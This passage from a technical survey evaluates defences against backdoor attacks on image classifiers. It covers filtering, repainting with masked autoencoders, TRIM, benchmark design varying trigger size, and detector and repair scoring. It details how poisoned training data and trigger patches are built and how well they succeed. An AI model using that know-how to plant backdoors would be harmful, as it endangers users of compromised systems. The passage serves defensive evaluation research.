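| 17×17 (28.2%) | Adversarial | 4.7 | 7.6% | 48.4 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| 23×23 (51.7%) | Variational | 9.8 | 7.2% | 77.7 | 14.1% | 6.8% |
| 23×23 (51.7%) | Adversarial | 5.1 | 28.1% | 77.7 | 8.3% | 28.0% |

The second table shows results for noise laid over the whole image. (The paper's own table swaps the headings of the last two columns, as a comparison with its main results shows.)

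| Opacity | Filter | Clean accuracy lost (points) | ASR | Triggered accuracy lost (points) | Clean images rejected | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Variational | 6.4 | 1.2% | 7.1 | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | Adversarial | 4.9 | 1.1% | 6.0 | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | Variational | 7.5 | 1.4% | 27.6 | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | Adversarial | 4.9 | 1.3% | 39.5 | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | Variational | 7.7 | 0.7% | 67.3 | 11.6% | 0.7% |
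| 0.5 | Adversarial | 5.3 | 7.0% | 72.3 | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | Variational | 7.9 | 0.2% | 80.8 | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | Adversarial | 6.1 | 31.4% | 80.7 | 8.9% | 31.7% |

The variational filter kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below about 7% in every test, even with a patch covering half the picture. Compression seems to be the reason, because a plain filter trained without the compression term was just as good against the smallest patch, but its ASR reached 64.4% for the largest.

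However, a repair can lower the ASR without restoring the correct class. With a noise trigger at an opacity of 0.7, the variational filter cut the ASR to 0.2%, but accuracy on triggered images was 80.8 points below normal. If the network's clean accuracy was about 95%, as it was at the lowest opacity, only about 14% of triggered images were classified correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

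The comparison rule works far better in this case because it doesn't need the true class. If the filtered image is unrecognisable, the network will probably give it some label other than the target class. If it does, the labels before and after filtering differ, and the defender rejects the image.

With the variational filter, the rule wrongly rejected 11–14% of clean images. This is acceptable to Do and colleagues because the classifier answers for fewer images but is no less accurate on those it accepts. Many applications, however, can't refuse one clean image in eight. With the adversarial filter, the rule rejected only 8–9% of clean images, but it missed 28% of the images with the largest patch.

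Do and colleagues cap the size of the generated masks when training the adversarial filter, because the generator tends to fool the filter by making ever larger triggers. The cap doesn't seem to explain the filter's weakness with large triggers, since the ASR for the largest patch was 30.0% without it.

The adversarial filter is sometimes safer than the variational filter. Against blended-picture triggers in the main CIFAR-10 test, it left an attack success rate of 2.0%, compared with 10.5% for the variational filter. A defender who expects cartoon overlays might therefore choose a different filter from one who expects large patches.

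Training either filter also requires clean, labelled data and gradients from the classifier. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 7,000 clean images. With 350 images and the same number of training steps, the variational filter's loss of clean accuracy rose from 7.7 to 11.3 points, and the attack success rate for triggers that change from image to image rose from 3.1% to 4.7%.

### Repainting suspicious tiles

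Repainting only the suspicious parts of an image should do less damage than filtering all of it. Sun and colleagues do this with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in the hidden parts of pictures. The defender needs only the label that the classifier returns:

1. Enlarge the image to 224×224 pixels if necessary and divide it into 14×14 tiles.
2. Hide a random 75% of the tiles and let the autoencoder fill them in. Repeat this 25 times and classify each restored picture.
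3. Give each tile an image score, based on how much the restored tile differs from the original, and a label score, based on how often hiding the tile went with a change in the classifier's answer.
4. Hide connected groups of high-scoring tiles. If the answer changes, raise their scores, and otherwise lower them.
5. Repaint the tiles with the highest combined scores and classify the result.

The two scores suit different trigger sizes. A single-pixel trigger barely changes a tile's appearance, so the image score can miss it, but hiding that tile removes the whole trigger. A large trigger is easy to see in the restored picture but hard to hide completely. With 75% of tiles hidden at random, a trigger within one tile is completely hidden 75% of the time, compared with about 32% for a trigger that covers four tiles and less than 8% for one that covers nine.

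Sun and colleagues tested this with checkerboard triggers of various sizes on CIFAR-10. The image score alone did poorly on a 1×1 trigger, and the label score alone became less effective as the checkerboard grew. The full method worked at every size they tried, with high clean accuracy.

Their results for coloured patches show the same pattern. For a 1×1 patch, the ASR was 20.0% with the image score alone, 0.5% with the label score alone and 0.6% with both. For a 3×3 patch, the figures were 2.9%, 1.7% and 0.5%. In both cases, the full method reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

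These patches cover at most 0.9% of the image. The method raises its thresholds until the repainted tiles make up no more than 25% of the image, on the grounds that a trigger shouldn't dominate it. A 16×16 patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image covers exactly 7×7 of the 14×14 tiles, or 25%. The defence can't repaint all of a 17×17 patch, although removing part of it might be enough to stop the attack. Sun and colleagues list triggers that cover the whole image as a limitation.

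The method also loses much more accuracy on harder datasets. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5% with the larger of the two autoencoders and to 59.0% with the smaller one.

### TRIM

TRIM divides the picture into objects and other regions instead of square tiles. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, designed it for a defender who can only send images to a classifier and see its answers. It processes each image as follows:

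1. Segment the image with the Segment Anything Model, which outlines regions without knowing what they are. On CIFAR-10, enlarge the image to 224×224 pixels first.
2. Discard very small regions, merge those that overlap heavily, and skip any region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. Describe each remaining region with features from a separate pretrained network. If a region closely resembles one from an earlier image, reuse the earlier decision about whether it is a trigger.
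4. Repaint one of the other regions, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and send the result to the classifier. If the answer changes, mark the region as suspicious. Do this for each region in turn.
5. Repaint all the suspicious regions together in the original image and use the classifier's new answer.

In one example, a yellow square made the network classify a cassette player as a tench, a kind of fish. Repainting the square corrected the classification, while repainting the mouse, the paper and the base of the monitor had no effect.

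TRIM fills each gap in a small image from the surrounding pixels. For larger images, it uses a diffusion model, which takes almost six seconds per repainted region. Reusing earlier decisions saves much of this time, but a wrong decision can then carry over to later images.

Step 4 can also wrongly flag part of the object as a trigger. Repainting a dog's head may change the classifier's prediction even if the picture is clean. The 25% limit protects large objects, but not small objects or separate parts of larger ones.

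### How far the results for 7×7 triggers go

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compare TRIM with three other defences. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size at a random position. ZIP (zero-shot image purification) transforms the image to restore the correct answer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe FLARE as a method that detects suspicious inputs at run time, but "dataset purification", the term used in the FLARE paper's title, normally means cleaning training images. They may therefore have used FLARE outside its intended setting.

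Their test with 7×7 triggers on CIFAR-10 covers a BadNets patch, a simulated physical patch and a clean-label attack. The table gives the averages across these attacks for 7×7 and 3×3 triggers, the latter calculated from their main results.

| Defence | 3×3, clean accuracy | 3×3, ASR | 7×7, clean accuracy | 7×7, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.35% | 98.72% | 83.41% | 96.98% |
| TRIM | 84.75% | 3.05% | 85.49% | 1.07% |
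| FLARE | 70.93% | 13.76% | 45.66% | 7.06% |
| ShrinkPad | 80.53% | 8.89% | 76.43% | 13.06% |
| ZIP | 78.76% | 39.14% | 68.75% | 63.93% |

TRIM has the lowest ASR and the highest clean accuracy of the four defences at 7×7. FLARE's ASR is also low, at 7.06%, but it classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly.

The 7×7 trigger covers only 4.8% of the image, far below the 25% limit, so the test doesn't show what happens when a trigger exceeds the limit and TRIM has to skip it. A solid 17×17 patch covers 28% and would exceed the limit if the segmentation treated it as one region. TRIM might still find the patch if the segmentation split it into smaller pieces, but the test doesn't cover that case. The paper's title describes the work as going "beyond small patches", but Neural Cleanse detected much larger squares in its original tests.

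The "blended" attack in the main results may not fill this gap for overlays. The table's caption gives the trigger size as 3×3 pixels, so the trigger may be a faint patch instead of a picture laid over the whole image.

TRIM's ASR fell from 3.05% with the 3×3 trigger to 1.07% with the 7×7 trigger, but the difference could come from the models, so it doesn't show that TRIM works better on larger triggers. The undefended BadNets model has a clean accuracy of 91.29% in the 3×3 test and 82.31% in the 7×7 test. A backdoor shouldn't normally reduce clean accuracy that much, so the two models seem to differ in more than trigger size.

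With the 7×7 BadNets trigger, TRIM's clean accuracy is 87.20%, almost 5 points higher than that of the same model without a defence. This is hard to explain because TRIM doesn't retrain the model, so it can raise clean accuracy only if repainting parts of clean images corrects more mistakes than it causes. In the 3×3 test, it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points. The figures may therefore come from different models or test images, and they don't establish that TRIM preserves or improves clean accuracy.

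Two other coincidences suggest copying errors. The undefended model's clean accuracy of 82.31% is the same as FLARE's against the 3×3 BadNets trigger, and ShrinkPad's clean accuracy against BadNets is 70.37% at both trigger sizes. If the undefended model's figure is a mistake, its real clean accuracy is unknown, and so is how much clean accuracy is lost by using TRIM.

The 7×7 results also don't include the share of triggered images that were classified correctly. That share can be low even when the ASR is close to zero, as the variational filter's results show.

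TRIM leads ZIP and ShrinkPad by enough that it may well be the best of the three against a 7×7 patch. This is less certain for a patch several times that size, because the area limit would have to be raised to include it. On CIFAR-10, going from a limit of 30% of the image to no effective limit raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 8.5% and the share of clean images with visible damage from 3.2% to 5.0%.

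Other settings can have a much larger effect. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the share of candidate regions selected for repair in a test on larger photographs, with a 24×24 patch covering 0.9% of the image. At 0.15, clean accuracy was 78.5%, almost the same as without the defence, and ASR was 3.6%. At 0.50, clean accuracy fell to 38.2% and ASR rose to 12.1%.

### Rejecting or repairing

Better repainting can't fully undo large solid patches, because the patch has replaced the pixels underneath. If it covers the left half of a handwritten digit, a 3 and an 8 may look the same in the half that remains. A generative model can draw a convincing digit, but it may be the wrong one. It can also draw eyes in place of sunglasses, but they may not look like the wearer's.

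A 16×16 patch in the corner of a photograph may cover only grass and sky, leaving a dog in the middle easy to recognise. Repair depends on how much of the object the trigger covers, so a defender needs to know how well a network without a backdoor classifies the same covered images. An overlay of moderate opacity leaves some information at every pixel, but in the noise tests the filters could recover little of it once the opacity reached 0.5.

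A defender who rejects images doesn't have to repair them, but needs another way to handle those cases. A face-recognition gate can call a guard or ask the visitor to take off the sunglasses. A car still has to respond to a stop sign after rejecting its image, so it would have to slow down, use its map or wait for a clearer view.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million images, of which 100 carry a 23×23 patch. At the rates measured for the variational filter, the comparison rule would catch about 93 of them but also reject about 141,000 clean images. STRIP with a 1% false-alarm rate would reject about 10,000 clean images.

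A defender can combine the two approaches by treating a changed answer as a warning and then checking how much of the image the repair replaced. If it replaced a small patch in the background, the new answer is probably usable. If it replaced much of the object, rejecting the image is safer, even if the repaired version looks natural and the network classifies it with high confidence.

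## Building shared attacks that vary trigger size

Many of the results so far don't isolate the effect of trigger size. Xiang and colleagues poisoned single classes, TRIM's two trigger sizes came from models with different clean accuracy, and TrojAI's model sets vary a trigger's size along with its shape, position and conditions. Measuring how size alone affects a defence requires building attacks that differ only in trigger size and running every defence on the same attacks.

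### The systematic study of trigger characteristics

*SoK* varied the properties of a trigger systematically, though mostly without defences. It tested four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with the images enlarged to 64, 128 and 224 pixels. The triggers were black, white or green square patches at five positions, with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. Poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 2%. The paper reports 11,120 backdoored models, including five repeats of each setting and two additional full-image attacks.

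Small increases in patch size sometimes made a weak attack strong. In one CIFAR-10 test at a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR on ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when the patch's side grew from 6% to 8%. With the larger patches, the poisoning rate had little effect on ASR. These results are the basis for the paper's finding that size affects ASR more than poisoning rate does. The comparison is reasonably fair because patch area and poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four.

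However, a patch with sides 8% as long as the image's covers only 0.64% of its area, so the largest patch in the study is proportionally smaller than a 3×3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. The finding is about how a tiny trigger becomes learnable and can't be extended to a patch that covers a quarter of the image.

The effect of trigger size may also depend on how the networks were trained. *SoK* started from pretrained networks and kept most of their layers frozen, which makes a backdoor harder to plant. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let the attacker train the model and found that trigger size had much less effect. As the trigger grew from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels on CIFAR-10, the ASR of most attacks rose by less than 10%. Opacity mattered more. With a 3×3 trigger, the ASR of most attacks dropped sharply once the opacity fell below 0.4.

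*SoK* also shows how easily a comparison can change two variables at once. It credits the colour white with raising GoogLeNet's ASR from 10% to almost 90%, but the patch is also in a different corner in each of the two plots it compares.

### A larger trigger may be a stronger attack

If a defence catches a 16×16 patch but misses a 3×3 one, the larger area may have helped, or the network may have learned the larger trigger better. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), one attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.7% to 96.5% as the patch grew from 10×10 to 50×50 pixels (0.2% to 5% of the enlarged image). Testing a defence on those two models would compare a backdoor that usually fails with one that almost always works. The learning curves of Cinà and colleagues also fell faster for larger patches.

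The two effects can offset each other. A larger trigger is harder for Neural Cleanse to detect because it must find a larger mask, while a better-learned trigger tends to leave clearer traces inside the network. A defence that performs equally well at every size may be helped by one effect and hindered by the other.

### A sweep of five squares

The main comparison uses square patches with sides of 3, 7, 10, 16 and 23 pixels on 32×32 images. Multiplying each side by seven makes the patch cover the same share of a 224×224 image. The last two columns give the share of the object that a solid patch hides, assuming the object fills the middle 20×20 pixels.

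| Side at 32×32 | Trigger area | Side at 224×224 | Object hidden, patch in corner | Object hidden, patch in centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 21 | 0% | 2% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 49 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 70 | 4% | 25% |
| 16 | 25% | 112 | 25% | 64% |
| 23 | 52% | 161 | 72% | 100% |

Sides in pixels mean little without the image size. On a 224×224 photograph, a 7×7 trigger would cover only 0.1%.

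The tester then builds the models as follows:

1. Draw one 23×23 pattern of random colours and cut the smaller patches from its bottom right corner. Every patch then has the same kind of texture and roughly the same contrast. For 224×224 images, enlarge each coloured pixel to a 7×7 block.
2. Put every patch in the bottom right corner of the image, in training and in testing, at an opacity of 1.
3. Choose 500 training images at random, 1% of CIFAR-10, and poison the same 500 at every size.
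4. Train one network design with one schedule, and repeat each size with several random starting points. Pang and colleagues used ten models per setting, which would make 50 here.
5. Train clean networks in the same way.
6. Give every defence the same material: one poisoned training set for each size, the networks trained on it, one set of clean images and one set of triggered test images.

ASR can vary a lot depending on which images are randomly selected for poisoning. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of selecting these images and found that the choice of method affected ASR at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%.

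Keeping the network design fixed matters at least as much. *SoK* ran Neural Cleanse on networks backdoored with green patches, keeping the patch size, position and poisoning rate the same. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor and the right target class on ResNet and AlexNet, flagged GoogLeNet but named the wrong class, and missed the backdoor on VGG. Someone comparing a small patch on ResNet with a large one on VGG could easily mistake this difference between networks for an effect of size.

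Data augmentation can also affect small and large patches differently. A common method for CIFAR-10 pads each training image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32×32 window. This completely removes a 3×3 corner patch about 40% of the time but always leaves at least 12×12 pixels of a 16×16 patch. Wu and colleagues found that networks sometimes learned images with a small patch more slowly than clean ones, and suspect that augmentation was the reason. Training without random crops lowers clean accuracy somewhat, but it prevents cropping from favoring the larger of the five patches.

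Because the patches are cut from one pattern, the tester can also check how much of the trigger is needed to activate the backdoor. The tester can put the 3×3 corner piece on test images and run them through the network trained on the 16×16 patch. If that piece alone produces the target class, a small part of the planted trigger is enough, and a small mask recovered by Neural Cleanse is correct. If no piece smaller than 10×10 works, the trigger is large in practice too. This test covers only pieces cut from that corner, so some other small pattern might still work.

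### Varying opacity separately

For the second sweep, the tester keeps the 16×16 patch and changes its opacity, for example to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The first sweep already produced the solid version. A 3×3 patch would be a poor choice because the attack may fail at low opacity, as it did for Pang and colleagues.

The sweeps include two patches with almost the same mask sum but different areas. A 16×16 patch at an opacity of 0.2 has a mask sum of 51 and covers about five times the area of a solid 7×7 patch, which has a mask sum of 49. If Neural Cleanse does equally well on both, mask sum probably affects its performance more than area does. The faint patch also leaves the object visible, so if a run-time repair succeeds on it but fails on a solid 16×16 patch, the failure is probably due to the pixels the solid patch hides.

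### Matching the attack success rate

In the first comparison, the tester keeps the poisoning rate fixed and lets the ASR vary. In the second, the tester adjusts the poisoning rate for each trigger size until all the attacks have about the same ASR, say 90%.

The shared value has to be below the ceiling, because at a poisoning rate that gives every patch an ASR of 100%, the networks may still have learned the patches to very different degrees. Pang and colleagues also record the model's confidence when an attack succeeds. This could in principle distinguish such attacks, but in their size sweep it stayed close to 1 for most attacks at every size. Lowering the poisoning rate until the ASR starts to fall is more informative.

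Suppose the 3×3 patch reaches a 90% attack success rate with 200 poisoned images and the 16×16 patch reaches it with only 25. Their poisoning rates are then 0.4% and 0.05%, and this difference affects defences too. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside 1% of the training set, or 500 images. At most, 40% of those would be poisoned for the small patch and 5% for the large one. The defence would look worse against the large patch because fewer images were poisoned, not because the patch is larger.

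The poisoning rate doesn't always have that effect. Wu and colleagues applied several repairs based on fine-tuning, including the one in Neural Cleanse, to networks with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. As the rate increased, the ASR after repair first rose and then fell sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning on clean images changes its weights more. For one clean-label attack, accuracy on the fine-tuning images before repair was 99% at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. Anti-Backdoor Learning was even more sensitive to the rate. Against the same attack, it isolated 500 images, none of which were poisoned at 5% and all of which were at 10%.

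The fixed-rate comparison shows what happens when an attacker simply chooses a bigger patch, while the matched-ASR comparison shows whether size still matters between equally successful attacks. Neither isolates size perfectly. If a defence gets worse as the trigger grows in both comparisons, size is a likely cause. If it gets worse only in the matched comparison, the poisoning rate is the first thing to suspect.

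### Running a clean model on triggered images

The tester runs the clean networks on the same triggered images, as in the acceptance check for repairs. The share they classify correctly shows how much accuracy they lose because the trigger hides pixels, and the share they assign to the target class shows how much of the ASR would occur without a backdoor.

Take an invented case with 9,000 test images from the nine classes other than the target. After a defence, the backdoored model sends 810 of the images with a 16×16 patch to the target class, an ASR of 9%. The clean model sends 540 of the same images there, or 6%. Let a be the share of images on which the backdoor still works, and b the clean model's rate. If the remaining images behave as they do in the clean model, then

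ASR = a + (1 − a) · b, so a = (ASR − b) / (1 − b)

This gives a = (0.09 − 0.06) / 0.94, or 3.2%. The table adds a 3×3 patch for comparison.

| | 3×3 patch | 16×16 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, true class | 93% | 70% |
| Clean model, target class | 1% | 6% |
| Defended model, ASR | 3% | 9% |
| Defended model, recovered accuracy | 87% | 65% |
| Share of images on which the backdoor still works | 2.0% | 3.2% |
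| Recovered accuracy relative to the clean model | 94% | 93% |

After the correction, attack success differs by about one percentage point between the two patch sizes, and recovery is almost equal. On the raw figures, the defence looks three times worse against the large patch and recovers 22 points less accuracy. The large patch still does more harm, since the user gets a wrong answer for 35% of the triggered images, but most of that harm comes from the pixels the patch covers.

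The correction matters for published results because the accuracy losses that Do and colleagues reported for their largest patches include both the damage from the filter and the accuracy any network would lose when a patch covers half the picture.

The clean model's errors may also favour one class. A pale patch might look like sky and make the model label many pictures "airplane", which would inflate the ASR if "airplane" were the target. Repeating the test with several target classes guards against this.

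An ordinary clean network has never seen the patch, so it may misclassify patched images partly because they are unfamiliar. A useful extra control is a network trained on correctly labeled images, with the patch added to a random selection from every class. This network learns to ignore the patch and use what remains visible. If it correctly classifies 80% of images with a 16×16 patch and the ordinary clean network classifies 70%, at least ten percentage points of the ordinary network's drop in accuracy were avoidable, and a good repair could beat that network.

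### Triggers other than square patches

Square triggers make size easy to control, but few attackers would carry one in practice. A fuller set of attacks adds three other kinds of trigger.

Testers can use a natural object, such as sunglasses on faces, to check whether the results carry over to things that already appear in ordinary photographs. They can paste the same pair over the eyes at several scales, then check the findings on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses. The position rule should place the glasses over the eyes rather than in a fixed corner of the image. The clean-model control should use the same photographs, because covering the eyes makes anyone harder to recognise.

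A visible overlay, such as a cartoon at an opacity of 0.2, distinguishes defences that work poorly when the trigger covers a large area from those that work poorly when image content is missing.

The third is a faint full-image trigger, such as the WaNet warp. Testing it alongside the 16×16 patch shows whether a method that works against the warp also works when the patch hides part of the image.

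These triggers differ from the squares in much more than size, so each one needs its own baseline and clean-model result. They show how far the findings from the squares extend and shouldn't be used as extra points on the same curve.

### Reporting the training size and the test size

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, point out that evaluations usually plant and activate a backdoor with the same trigger; an attacker doesn't have to. In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger overlays at test time generally produced a higher ASR, provided the training overlay was strong enough for the network to learn.

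A stronger training trigger can make an attack less effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the attacker chooses the strength of the training trigger but not the test trigger. The ASR peaks at a finite training strength and then declines, possibly because strongly marked images are so easy to classify that they have less influence on what the network learns. The accompanying experiment used a 2×2 patch, so it doesn't show whether enlarging the trigger has the same effect as strengthening it.

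The phrase "a 16×16 trigger" is ambiguous when an attack uses one trigger size in training and another at test time. Data cleaning processes images with the training trigger, while run-time screening processes images with the test trigger. If a paper reports only one size for such an attack, readers can't tell which defence was tested against the large patch.

The main sweep should use equal sizes in training and testing. The tester can then try all five patches on each trained network, which gives 25 combinations of training and test size without retraining. Feng and colleagues define a trigger generalisation gap as the ASR with the training trigger minus the average ASR with other triggers, and set it to zero if it is negative. For a size sweep it is better to keep negative values, because a network trained on a small patch may respond more strongly to a larger one.

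The trigger's position has to match as well. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not at the bottom. Moving the patch while enlarging it could make a working backdoor seem not to work.

### What TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench supply

Two open-source platforms already provide much of the code. TrojanZoo includes 8 attacks and 14 defences, and lets users set the size, opacity and pattern of the trigger. Its results show why shared attacks are useful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, STRIP caught only 7% of images with a standard BadNets trigger, barely better than flagging images at random. Gao and colleagues had reported that STRIP missed none on CIFAR-10 at a lower false-alarm rate.

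Pang and colleagues' standard experiments don't cover large triggers. The usual size on CIFAR-10 is 3×3, their attack tests stop at 5×5, and their tests of input filters compare 3×3 with 6×6, or 3.5% of the image. NEO, a filter that covers parts of the image to see whether the classifier's answer changes, caught more of the 6×6 triggers. They describe STRIP, another filter, as less sensitive to trigger size but also less effective against larger triggers. Attacks adapted to a particular defence also became more effective with larger triggers.

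BackdoorBench is bigger, with 20 attacks and 32 defences tested against each other in 11,492 evaluations across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. It also measures recovered accuracy, under the name "robust accuracy". Users can download the poisoned training and test data along with the trained networks, so the same attacks can be used to test defences at every stage.

Trigger size does not vary in the benchmark's main results. Wu and colleagues varied the size of the BadNets patch and the opacity of the overlay only to measure how the attack success rate changed without a defence. In their sensitivity tests for defences, they changed each defence's settings but not the attacks. The benchmark does include several full-image triggers. It classes the blended overlay as invisible, although a cartoon overlay can be easy to see.

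The two platforms also use different conventions for opacity. BackdoorBench gives a blending ratio, where 0.2 means a faint overlay, while TrojanZoo gives a transparency, where 0.2 means a nearly solid trigger and 0.8 a faint one. The formula in the TrojanZoo paper multiplies the trigger by this number, which would make it an opacity, but the results make sense only if it is a transparency. Anyone who copies settings between the platforms should inspect a few triggered images before training.

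Adding the five squares to BackdoorBench takes little new code. The user supplies a function that turns a clean image into a triggered one, and the platform selects the images to poison and changes their labels. The main work is training the networks, saving the list of poisoned images so that every size uses the same ones, and running the clean models, since results for existing triggers can't be used for a 16×16 or 23×23 patch.

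## Scoring defences and reading the head-to-head results

After running every defence on the same attacks, a tester needs scores that fit what each defence does. A detector classifies a model as clean or backdoored, while a repair changes the model, which may make it safer, less accurate or both.

### Scoring a detector

A detector is scored by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean models it flags. Either rate means little alone. For example, a detector that flags every model has a TPR of 100%.

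A single accuracy figure can also mislead. The detector in *CLIP-Inspector* classified 47 of 50 models correctly, or 94%, but 40 of the 50 had a backdoor, so flagging every model would have scored 80%. AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of clean and backdoored models, was 0.973 for this detector and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing.

The TrojAI organisers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a detector assigns to the correct verdict. If a model is clean, a detector that gives it a 90% chance of being backdoored has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance has a loss of 6.9, although both misclassify it. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties. The programme eventually switched to AUC.

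AUC has a different weakness, which is that it ignores the threshold. A detector that scores every clean model 0.90 and every backdoored model 0.91 has a perfect AUC, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag them all. A defender with one model to judge needs a threshold, so the tester should set one using other models and report the TPR and FPR at that threshold.

Varying the trigger size can change only the TPR, since clean models have no trigger. The threshold should therefore stay the same for every size. If the tester adjusted it for each patch, the TPR could stay high for large patches while false alarms rose unnoticed.

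### Scoring a repair

The main scores for a repair are the ASR, the clean accuracy and the recovered accuracy, for each trigger size and alongside the clean-model control. The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines the first two:

DER = [max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, clean accuracy before − clean accuracy after) + 1] / 2

If a repair lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 90% and the ASR from 100% to 5%, the rating is

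(0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96

The TrojAI leaderboard used another combined score, Fidelity, which multiplies the share of the ASR that the repair removes by the share of clean accuracy that it keeps. In the same case, Fidelity is 0.95 × (90/93), or 0.92. The table applies both scores to five invented repairs.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 93% → 90% | 100% → 5% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
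| No accuracy lost | 93% → 93% | 100% → 8% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| No attack succeeds | 93% → 85% | 100% → 0% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Nothing changes | 93% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Network always gives the same non-target class | 93% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 0.585 | 0.11 |

The first three repairs have the same DER, but users would notice the difference between them. If a system classifies a million clean images and 100 triggered ones, the second repair lets 8 attacks through without reducing accuracy, while the third stops every attack but adds about 80,000 mistakes. The last row shows a worse problem, because a useless network gets a higher DER than an unrepaired one.

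Published results contain similar ties. In Amula and colleagues' tests with real sunglasses, the prototype-guided repair has a DER of 0.80 and sharpness-aware fine-tuning has a DER of 0.78, even though far fewer attacks succeeded after the repair and fine-tuning kept far more clean accuracy.

DER also does not measure recovered accuracy, which matters most for large triggers. With Do and colleagues' variational filter, the network probably classified correctly only about 14% of images with the strongest noise overlay. Yet if every attack succeeded before filtering, the filter's DER is 0.96, the same as in the worked case.

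DER also depends on the strength of the original attack. A perfect repair scores 0.70 against a small patch with an ASR of 40% and 1 against a large patch with an ASR of 100%. A plot of DER against patch size would then make the repair appear to work better on large triggers. Fidelity avoids this problem because it divides by the original ASR.

### What twenty models can show

Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 backdoored models. Its observed TPR is 90%, but another 20 models might give a different figure. The Wilson interval estimates the range in which the true rate probably lies. If p is the observed share, n the number of models and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are

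[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, this gives 83.6% plus or minus 13.7 points, or about 70% to 97%.

If the same detector catches 14 of 20 models with a larger patch, the interval is 48% to 85%. The TPR is 20 points lower, but Fisher's exact test gives about a 24% chance of a gap at least this big if patch size made no difference. The tester would need about 60 models per size to have an 80% chance of confirming a true drop from 90% to 70%. With ten per size, the tester could detect only a much larger drop.

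Comparing two detectors takes fewer models when both are tested on the same ones. The tester can ignore the models on which the detectors agree. If one detector catches four models that the other misses, and the reverse never happens, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 1 in 8, which is only weak evidence that the first detector is better.

Estimating the false positive rate (FPR) also requires enough clean models. If a defence raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, its true FPR could still be as high as 16%. With ten clean models, the number in the CLIP test, it could be as high as 28%.

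These calculations assume that the models are independent. Reese and colleagues note that networks fine-tuned from one source model tend to have similar weights, while networks trained from scratch vary more. Twenty models fine-tuned from the same source may all fail together, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

### How researchers have tested defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (not the *SoK* on trigger characteristics), examined how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They surveyed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments.

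The survey found that most researchers rely on easy datasets. Researchers tested about 73% of the defences on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. In the paper's introduction, this is the share that used either dataset, but in its conclusion it is the share that used no others, which is a much stronger claim. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

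About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, with 67% doing so at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. This conflicts with the introduction's statement that such tests almost never happen, though the tests may still be weak.

Only about 5% of the papers reported running time. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although more have done so in recent years. At AI conferences, about 65% of the papers reported the ASR and 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%, so readers of many of these papers can't calculate a DER.

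Abad and colleagues also complain that researchers test too many simple, visible patches and too few subtle triggers. But even a 3×3 patch is visible, so the literature may still cover large triggers poorly.

### Results across families

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four network designs (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the transformer ViT-B/16). They tested five attacks: a BadNets patch, a blended overlay, the WaNet warp, an adversarial pattern called AdvDoor and a clean-label attack called Narcissus. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20%, with a rate of zero as a control. The list of selected defences has 16 names, which matches the number in the abstract, but the introduction gives the number as 15.

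The head-to-head comparisons did not vary trigger size, so they can't show how a defence responds to a larger patch. They do show whether its performance carries over to other datasets and networks.

The table averages the published figures over the four poisoning rates. Metasift tries to sift a clean subset out of poisoned training data. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, and I-BAU repairs the model through adversarial unlearning. The undefended ImageNet-1K figures cover only the patch, overlay and warp attacks, because the other two hardly worked there.

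| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet-1K, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
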